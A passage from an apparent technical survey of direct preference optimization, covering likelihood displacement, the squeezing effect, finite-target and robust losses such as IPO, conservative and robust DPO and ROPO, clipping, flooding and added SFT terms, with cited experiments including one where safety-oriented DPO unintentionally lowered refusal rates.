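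Real unembeddings have a similar geometry. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, so the net change depends on which effect is larger.

Longer responses bring in a hidden embedding at every position. Let $S_w$ be the sum of these over the preferred response and $S_l$ the sum over the dispreferred one:

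$$S_w = \sum_{k} \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}, \qquad S_l = \sum_{k} \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

The bold $\mathbf{h}$ is the embedding of the prompt plus the first $k-1$ tokens of the response, and has nothing to do with the log-ratio gap. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is positive when $\langle S_w, S_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|S_w\|^2$. This is the same as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the preferred response to become less likely, except that it uses summed embeddings instead of gradients.

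The CHES score simplifies the theorem behind it. The theorem multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, and CHES sets every coefficient to 1 because most are positive in practice. The theory itself treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, whereas a real network computes them all from shared weights.

The simplified score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, which can be computed in one forward pass over the data, and formed groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of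 the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long dispreferred response tends to raise the CHES score. A length-normalized version corrects for this by averaging the embeddings over each response's tokens instead of summing them.

### Where the lost probability goes

If every response a team tracks becomes less likely, some untracked response must become more likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) use the softmax function to explain which one. A gradient step that pushes one token down lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest boost, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

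The table shows one step of size 1 on the logits of four tokens, where A is the model's top choice and B is the preferred token.

| Token | Before | Push D down | Push A down | Push D down and B up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% | 32.6% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

When the step pushes down D, which was already unlikely, D loses less than one percentage point of probability but A gains nine, mostly from B and C. When the step pushes down A instead, all the other tokens gain.

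Ren and Sutherland prove that the token being pushed down always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The effect on the remaining tokens is only a tendency. It is worse when the model's predictions are concentrated on a few tokens and when the dispreferred token is already unlikely. Both conditions are common with off-policy data, meaning responses written by people or by other models. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly argues that, in models that process images and text, squeezing occurs when the dispreferred response is easy to reject and DPO's weight doesn't shrink that response's gradient enough.

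To look for the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the labelled responses, rephrasings of them, answers to other questions and scrambled text, and all of these became less likely during DPO. They also fed the model each preferred response token by token and added up the log-probabilities of its top choice at every position. That sum rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. The rise shows the predictions becoming more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may be why over-trained models repeat phrases. The sum is a useful fifth curve to log, though it isn't the log-probability of any text the model would write, since each choice follows the preferred response's earlier tokens.

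More epochs of SFT before DPO sped up the decline, because SFT on preferred responses alone concentrates the predictions and leaves the dispreferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore tried SFT on both responses in each pair, so that DPO would start with a likely dispreferred response. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model did worse at first, winning only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary SFT model. After both models had four epochs of DPO, the one trained on both responses won 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku.

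The main objection to the squeezing explanation is that a real DPO step also pushes B up, which more than makes up for the squeezing in the last column of the table. Razin and colleagues prove that the upward push always outweighs the squeezing when the responses are single tokens and the hidden embedding stays fixed, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement in that setting. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two effects can cancel when the contexts are identical, but they expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, as happens once two longer responses have diverged.

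### Where the explanations disagree

In all three explanations, the harm comes from the downward push on the dispreferred response, which spreads to other responses. The explanations differ on which pairs are risky. Yuan and colleagues and Razin and colleagues point to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model, while Ren and Sutherland point to pairs whose dispreferred response already had a low probability under the model.

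The practical advice can conflict. Sampling both responses from the model avoids responses it is unlikely to produce, but can easily yield two versions of the same answer, while choosing clearly different responses may bring in text the model would never generate.

Later papers don't agree on one cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to prediction errors that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to the implicit reward, which doesn't properly account for unseen responses. This explanation is close to likelihood underdetermination, which is why the DPO loss allows solutions that make the preferred response less likely.

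*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead distinguishes three patterns. In absolute drift, both labelled responses become less likely. In squeezing, probability also gathers on the model's most confident outputs. In valley collapse, the probability of already unlikely responses falls disproportionately far. These distinctions are more useful for interpreting training curves, because a drop in the probability of both responses doesn't by itself show that the model's most confident outputs have become more likely.

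### When a response should fall

A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be correct. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step makes a response more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins a smaller share.

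At the start of training, the predicted share of wins is 50% for every response. A response that won one comparison and lost three should therefore become less likely, even though one pair in the dataset marks it as preferred. A response that wins 60% of the time should become more likely until the prediction reaches 60%, and less likely again if the prediction overshoots.

In the usual dataset, with one label per pair and no shared responses, a preferred response has a win rate of 100%, so the predicted win rate is always lower and the theorem never justifies a fall in the response's likelihood. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for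 one response to change the likelihood of others.

The theorem leaves out such effects. Its formula for the change in a response's likelihood contains only that response's own gradient, so it resembles the entanglement formulas without the inner product. The theorem is most useful as a baseline. If each response has only one label, the labels don't support lowering a preferred response's likelihood, so any fall is a side effect of training.

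### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Whether a drop in the preferred response's probability does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

They showed both with very simple training runs. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it would say such a thing. After one epoch of SFT, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. They kept only runs in which the loss never rose. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, averaged over runs.

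| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no"; "Yes" in several spellings |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

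The largest fall in the table is harmless. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but it switched to variants such as a lower-case "yes" with a space before it. The falls in the other rows are smaller, but some involve a switch to the opposite answer.

The harm was sometimes temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 the lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and the model was giving the right kind of answer again. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure", some runs moved towards "No" or "Never" by step 5, but by step 100 "Sure" had gained 0.86. These runs show that DPO can pass through the opposite answer during training, though not that it ends there, so stopping early is not automatically safer.

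The experiment also shows that displacement doesn't require conflicting examples, shared endings or limited model capacity, since it used a single prompt, one-token answers and an 8-billion-parameter model. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped SFT, and with the IPO loss, which has a finite target for the gap.

Harm is more likely on some tasks than others. A math problem has few correct answers, so almost all the probability that a correct solution loses goes to wrong ones. An open-ended request has many equally good answers, so the lost probability can go to another good one. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign for such requests, because DPO has produced many capable general assistants. Log-probability curves can't distinguish harmful displacement from benign displacement, so a team has to sample responses during training and score them for the behaviour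 it wants.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues' most striking result came from safety training. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties.

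One epoch of DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training did not aim to make the models more helpful, so the drop was not a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The preference pairs caused the drop in refusal rates. The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another, like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", makes much of what the two responses have in common less likely, and here that is the refusal itself. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals had the highest length-normalized CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues trained on either kind alone, refusal rates dropped again.

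They compared three remedies:

- Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates.
- Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.
- Training on "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal, caused no displacement and no drop.

The filter keeps only 5% of about 370 training pairs, which is fewer than 20. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. Training on so few pairs also means far fewer updates in one epoch, which could by itself explain why the model didn't get worse, though not why it got better. Anyone who copies the method should compare it with a random subset of the same size. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following.

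The high learning rate may have made the loss of refusals worse. The run on the original pairs used the largest rate at which training remained stable, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is ten times the rate in the TeleChat2 recipe.

The experiment also suggests that pairs with similar responses are riskier than pairs with an unlikely dispreferred response. The models had written the original responses themselves, so squeezing should have been weak, yet refusals fell sharply. The gold responses came from various other models and caused no displacement. However, the gold runs used a learning rate five times lower, which could also account for some of the difference.

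## Limiting the gap: label smoothing, finite targets and clipping

On a pair with one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. Conservative DPO, IPO and the hinge loss instead stop falling at a finite gap, so they no longer push the gap toward infinity, but they don't constrain the likelihood of the preferred response any more than DPO does.

### Losses with a finite target

Conservative DPO borrows label smoothing from classification. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so it gives the loss for the opposite label a weight of $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit the method to Mitchell (2023). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address DPO's infinite gaps. IPO uses least squares to fit every gap to the same number. The hinge loss comes from SLiC, which adds a regularization term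 to it. This loss has a constant gradient with respect to the gap until the gap reaches a threshold.

| Loss | Formula for one pair | Slope in $h$ | Lowest at | Gap at beta 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ | infinity | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | $-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ | $-\beta\,[\sigma(-\beta h)-\varepsilon]$ | $\beta h=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ | 21.97 |
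| IPO | $\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | $2h-\frac{1}{\beta}$ | $h=\frac{1}{2\beta}$ | 5 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | $-\beta$, then 0 | $\beta h\ge 1$ | 10 or more |

Multiplying the slope by $\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$ gives the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. All three finite targets are proportional to $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ again determines where the optimum is.

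The targets differ more than they appear to in the table, because the gap is a logarithm. At a gap of 5 nats, the policy has multiplied the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one by 148. At 10 nats the factor is about 22,000. At 21.97 nats it is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, so that target is not conservative even though it is finite.

If the gap overshoots, conservative DPO and IPO pull it back. The hinge loss doesn't, since it is zero everywhere past the threshold.

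IPO's target also depends on how the code defines the gap. *TSO* (Chen, Yi et al., 2024) multiplies the gap by a beta of 0.1 and fits the result to $1/(2\tau)$ with $\tau=0.2$, so the target for the gap itself is 25 nats. If the code averages log-probabilities over tokens, a target of 5 means 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats for two responses of 200 tokens each. Chowdhury and colleagues keep the same target but write the loss as $(\beta h-\frac12)^2$, which makes the gradient 100 times smaller at beta 0.1.

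Some methods subtract a "target margin" $\gamma$ inside the DPO loss, giving $-\log\sigma(\beta h-\gamma)$. This loss still has no finite optimum on a pair with one label. Where annotators disagree, the margin widens the best gap, but by less than $\gamma/\beta$, because reversed labels carry the margin too. With 60% agreement and $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 1 raises the best gap from 4.1 to 7.3 nats. With an even split, the best gap stays at zero. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own margin and interpret this as adaptive label smoothing. Their argument equates the values of the two losses but not their slopes, which differ because a larger margin strengthens the push on the gap and more smoothing weakens it.

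### Equal gaps still get equal losses

Conservative DPO, IPO and the hinge loss still depend only on the gap $h$, so they do nothing about likelihood underdetermination. The policies P1 and P2 give the preferred response probabilities of 0.90 and 0.009 respectively, but both have a gap of 4.50 nats. Both policies therefore have a loss of 0.538 under conservative DPO, 0.25 under IPO and 0.55 under the hinge loss.

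A smaller target may still reduce the damage in practice. In the earlier example of two entangled gradients, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 1.8 nats while the gap grew by 3.4. If that ratio held throughout a run, the preferred response would be 14 times less likely by the time the gap reached IPO's 5 nats, about 200 times less likely at the hinge's 10, and about 110,000 times less likely at conservative DPO's 21.97. Real gradients change during training, so these numbers are only illustrative. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO, so a finite target doesn't prevent it.

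### Conservative and robust DPO correct in opposite directions

Conservative DPO looks like a correction for wrong labels, and Chowdhury and colleagues show how it relates to one. Suppose each recorded label is the true preference flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. The loss that makes the recorded labels most probable is then

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\beta h)\big]$$

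Moving the logarithm inside the sum gives an upper bound on this loss, and that bound is conservative DPO. On a pair with one label, the exact loss keeps falling toward $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The finite target comes from the approximation rather than the model of label noise, so conservative DPO is a stabilizing trick even for someone who believes the noise model.

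Chowdhury and colleagues object that both losses are biased, because their average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. They propose robust DPO instead:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The sign of the second term has changed, and the result is rescaled. To see what this does, use the identity $\log\sigma(-\beta h)=\log\sigma(\beta h)-\beta h$. Both methods then become the DPO loss plus a straight line:

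$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\beta h$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta h$$

The conservative line slopes up and eventually outweighs DPO's shrinking push. The robust line slopes down. As the gap grows, the first term of the robust loss goes to zero and the second goes to minus infinity, so on a single labelled pair the loss has no lower bound. Its slope is

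$$-\beta\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big]$$

which never vanishes. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight in brackets never drops below 0.125. At a gap of 50 nats with beta 0.1, DPO's weight is 0.007 and robust DPO's is 0.132, about 20 times as large.

The loss is nevertheless unbiased. Let $c=\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and suppose the true preference is for $y_w$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right, and the pair contributes $-\log\sigma(\beta h)-c\beta h$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped, and the pair contributes $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)+c\beta h$. The average is

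$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\varepsilon\beta h-(1-2\varepsilon)\,c\,\beta h=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

The flips add $\varepsilon\beta h$ to the average loss, and the straight line removes exactly that amount.

This cancellation needs both right and wrong labels, either on the same pair or on similar pairs that the model is too simple to fit separately. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit every pair separately, nothing cancels, and each gap grows without limit in the direction of its recorded label, even if that label was flipped.

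The table shows the best gap for one pair that annotators label many times, at each share of recorded labels that favor $y_w$. Both $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.1.

| Recorded share | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 15.2 | infinite | 4 | 10 |
| 100% | infinite | 22.0 | no lower bound on the loss | 5 | 10 or more |

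Under robust DPO's noise model, a recorded share of 90% means that the preference was unanimous and a tenth of the labels were flipped. Random flips have already pulled the recorded share towards one half, and conservative DPO's smoothing pulls it further instead of correcting it. The hinge column has a different flaw, which is that narrow and overwhelming majorities get the same gap.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for robust DPO, but they rule out unlimited gaps by assuming bounds on the parameters and on the scores the policy can give to responses. The guarantee on the final reward also requires a log-linear policy and a starting model whose responses cover the feature space well. Under these conditions, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate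 of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

The noise in the loss also grows with the gap. Before the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, random flips give the loss a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\beta^2h^2$, so robust DPO is least reliable on the pairs with the largest gaps.

The two methods are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues print the conservative DPO formula under the name robust DPO. In their tests, the baseline with that name averaged 42.0 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.7 for DPO, and 20.3 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 19.9 for DPO. If their code matches the printed formula, these scores measure label smoothing rather than robust DPO.

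*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) prints the robust formula correctly, then adapts it to a loss that scores segments of a response. The adapted formula uses the same loss in both terms, so it simplifies to the ordinary loss with no correction. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes robust DPO as a distributionally robust method with a worst-case component, but the derivation corrects an average and contains no worst case.

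### Tests with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses where they knew the truth. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They wrote four reviews per opening, formed pairs from them, dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, and trained on 10,000 of the rest after flipping each label with probability 40%. After 1,000 steps, the average rewards were:

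| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

Robust DPO recovered all the performance lost to the flipped labels. Conservative DPO and IPO, the two losses that reduce the gap when it grows too large, did worse than plain DPO.

The weights help explain this. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, robust DPO's weight lies between 2 and 3 for every pair, so the 60% of labels that are right have more total influence than the 40% that are wrong. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to the label, and once the policy ranks most pairs correctly, many of those pairs have flipped labels.

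The test also suits the method. The noise is exactly the kind robust DPO assumes, and each review can appear in up to three pairs, so other comparisons can outweigh a flipped label. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, which a single flip rate cannot represent.

Label smoothing did better in RLHF than in DPO. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and then used reinforcement learning, label smoothing raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94. Results for smoothing in RLHF therefore may not carry over to DPO.

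Robust DPO's advantage shrinks with larger models and more varied text. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each model's summary better than the dataset's preferred summary.

| Method | Mistral-7B, no added flips | Mistral-7B, 40% flipped | Llama-2-7B, no added flips | Llama-2-7B, 40% flipped |
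|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 35.2 |
| IPO | 62.0 | 45.2 | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| Robust DPO | 62.4 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| ROPO | 79.0 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

The judge compared 500 summaries per model, so a difference of three points could easily be due to chance. Robust DPO clearly beat DPO on Llama but not on Mistral. IPO scored lower on Mistral but 16 points higher on Llama, so it is hard to say whether a finite target helps or hurts under noise.

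Liang and colleagues also tested conservative DPO, and it often did badly. On UltraFeedback, with no added flips, the Mistral model trained with it won 76.3% of comparisons, against 90.6% for DPO. But the formula in their appendix has $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ swapped. The swapped loss is minimized at a gap of minus 21.97 nats in the standard example, so it trains the model to prefer the dispreferred response. It is unclear whether the code had the same error, so these scores are poor evidence about label smoothing.

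### A loss that discounts labels the policy rejects

ROPO, the method that did best in that table, takes another approach to wrong labels. It reduces the weight of a pair when the policy strongly disagrees with the label. The loss adds a second term to DPO:

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)+\alpha\,\sigma(-\beta h)\Big]$$

Its gradient has the weight

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

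With $\alpha=14$, the value used in the main experiments, this weight is close to its maximum of 1 when the policy favours neither response. When the policy strongly favours the rejected response, the weight falls to 0.25, while DPO's weight approaches its maximum.

ROPO tolerates label noise but produces larger gaps. Liang and colleagues prove that the added term alone is lowest when the model predicts a preference with certainty, however narrow the majority. The full loss also exaggerates the majority, but less. When 60% of labels prefer a response, the gap that minimizes the full loss at beta 0.1 is 20.4 nats, against 4.1 for DPO, so the policy behaves as if 88% preferred it. On a pair with one label, the minimizing gap is infinite. ROPO therefore reduces the influence of flipped labels but makes overconfidence worse, and like the other losses it does not determine the preferred response's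 likelihood.

The win rates in the table reflect more than the loss, because ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and then adds new pairs with the model's own responses as the dispreferred ones. Liang and colleagues added these parts one at a time for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, discarding pairs raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part, but in this run the loss contributed twice as much. With no added flips, the new loss reduced the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%.

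### From PPO's clip to clipped preference losses

Clipping came to preference optimization from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. PPO samples responses from the current policy and takes several training steps on them. Let $r_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and let $A_t$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better that token was than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

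$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\delta=0.2$, a good token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad token stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. (The appendix of the TSO paper places the advantage outside the minimum, which is right only when the advantage is positive.)

After each round of updates, PPO samples again and measures the ratios relative to the new policy. The clip therefore limits each round but not the total distance the policy can travel. An offline loss has no new samples, and its reference model usually stays fixed, so a clip there permanently removes a pair's gradient once the pair has moved far enough.

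Replacing $h$ in the DPO loss with $\min(h, 50)$ makes the loss flat above 50 nats, so gaps of 50, 500 and 5,000 nats give the same loss. Updates from other pairs can still change a pair's gap in that region through the shared weights, and the pair's own loss does nothing to oppose them. A two-sided clip also removes the gradient below −50 nats, where the policy is most wrong about the pair and DPO's gradient would otherwise be largest.

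Chen, Yi and colleagues clip the two responses separately. If $a_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response and $a_l$ is that of the dispreferred one, their dual clip loss is

$$\max(0,\;\gamma_w-\beta a_w)+\max(0,\;\gamma_l+\beta a_l)$$

They set $\gamma_w$ to 20, $\gamma_l$ to 10 and beta to 0.1. The loss therefore stops pushing the dispreferred response's log-probability down once it has fallen by 100 nats, and stops pushing the preferred response's log-probability up once it has risen by 200 nats.

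Few responses' log-probabilities can rise that far. The 200-token response in the earlier example starts at −139 nats and cannot go above zero. The first clip never takes effect for such a response, so the response's term is an SFT term with coefficient beta, plus a constant.

Until one of the clips takes effect, the loss equals $\gamma_w+\gamma_l-\beta h$. It depends only on the gap, so it is 29.55 for both P1 and P2. It also gives every pair the same weight, like the unweighted method that led Rafailov and colleagues' model to repeat "when". Unlike that method, it eventually stops pushing the rejected response down. Only the upward push on the preferred response then remains, so a fall in the probability of both responses raises the loss.

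The training curves are consistent with this explanation. The implicit reward of the preferred responses fell under DPO. With dual clipping, it followed a similar path early in training, then rose once training stopped pushing down the dispreferred responses. A larger $\gamma_l$ made this happen later and left the implicit rewards of both preferred and dispreferred responses lower.

The benchmark evidence is weaker. Chen, Yi and colleagues trained a 66-billion-parameter model with each loss. They report that dual clipping raised the score from 20.91 with DPO to 23.65 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and from 25.74 to 28.87 on AlpacaEval 2, which also tests instruction following. They describe both runs as using 10,000 pairs, but the DPO scores on all four benchmarks match those in another table for DPO on 30,000 pairs. One of the two labels is presumably wrong, so the runs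 may not have used the same amount of data. Their main results also give different scores for DPO on 30,000 pairs, 19.40 on Arena-Hard and 27.84 on AlpacaEval 2. The difference between the two DPO scores on AlpacaEval 2 is about two thirds of the apparent gain from clipping.

### A clip that leaves the optimum alone

In dual clipping, the thresholds help determine which policies minimize the loss. The clip in chi-squared preference optimization, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, follows from the method's theory and doesn't change the solution the method is designed to find.

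The method starts by changing the penalty in the RLHF objective. To the KL divergence it adds a chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios between the policy and the reference model much more heavily. Let $\rho=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The same steps that lead to DPO then give an implicit reward of

$$\beta\,(\rho+\log\rho)$$

where DPO has $\beta\log\rho$. An implicit reward of 1 at beta 0.1 requires a ratio of about 22,000 under DPO but only 7.9 under this formula.

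The loss clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards to lie between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward any response can have, and then applies $-\log\sigma$ as DPO does. If true rewards lie between zero and $R_{\max}$, two of them can never differ by more than $R_{\max}$, so the clip never affects the optimal policy. It only prevents extreme values from invalidating the statistical proof.

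The extra $\rho$ also distinguishes P1 from P2, because lowering both ratios by the same factor now changes the difference. At beta 0.1, with a clip too wide to take effect, P1 has a loss of 0.421 and P2 has 0.493, so this distinction comes from the new penalty rather than the clip. On a pair with one label, every difference past the threshold still gives the same loss, and a policy can reach the threshold by making the dispreferred response extremely unlikely while the preferred one also becomes less likely.

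*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists both this method and DPO plus an SFT term as the variants whose guarantees depend on how well the data cover a single good policy, rather than every policy the model might learn. The paper proposes instead to train several small DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and combine them pessimistically.

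### A floor on the training loss

Flooding, a trick from ordinary classification, limits the training loss instead of the gap. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) introduced it for models that already classify every training example correctly but whose loss is still falling. It replaces the average loss $R$ with $b+|R-b|$, where $b$ is a chosen floor. *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (2023) shows that training follows the usual gradient descent when the loss is above $b$ and switches to gradient ascent when it is below, so the loss hovers around $b$.

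The same thing happens in DPO, where the loss keeps falling long after the policy orders every training pair correctly. Nobody appears to have published a test of flooding on a preference loss, but its effect can be partly predicted from the algebra.

A floor on the average doesn't limit individual gaps. An average loss of 0.1 is compatible with half the pairs at 0.2 and the other half near zero, with enormous gaps. A later variant called iFlood, which *AdaFlood* (2023) describes, applies the floor to each example instead. For DPO, that would set the best gap at

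$$h=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(e^{b}-1\big)$$

A loss floor of 0.105 gives a target gap of 21.97 nats at beta 0.1, the same as conservative DPO with 10% smoothing. Near that target, flooding would keep DPO's full gradient and reverse its sign when the loss falls below the floor, while the gradient of conservative DPO would shrink to zero.

AdaFlood uses an auxiliary model to set a higher loss floor for harder examples. In preference data, this would give close pairs smaller target gaps than obvious ones, which neither IPO nor a single smoothing rate can do when each pair has one label. But the DPO loss with any floor is still a function of $h$, so P1 and P2 would again have the same loss.

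## Keeping the preferred response likely: added likelihood terms, penalties and floors

Finite targets and clips that act on the gap leave P1 and P2 tied. To break the tie, a loss has to depend on more than the gap, most commonly through an added SFT term for the preferred response.

### What the SFT term adds

The combined loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

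where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the SFT term. P1 and P2 both have a DPO loss of 0.493, but their negative log-likelihoods are 0.105 and 4.711. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the totals are 0.514 for P1 and 1.435 for P2, so the loss now favours the policy that produces the preferred response.

The gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\big[\beta\sigma(-\beta h)+\alpha\big]\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) + \beta\sigma(-\beta h)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

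As the gap grows, $\sigma(-\beta h)$ goes to zero, and so do both DPO parts of the gradient. Only $\alpha\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ remains, which is ordinary supervised training on preferred responses and doesn't depend on the reference model. On a single pair, the combined loss is lowest when the policy gives the preferred response probability 1. If the reference model gives that response a log-probability of −139 nats, that policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 139 nats.

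*Rethinking DPO* reports an experiment in which the SFT term pushed the probability of preferred responses towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model. The experiment trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

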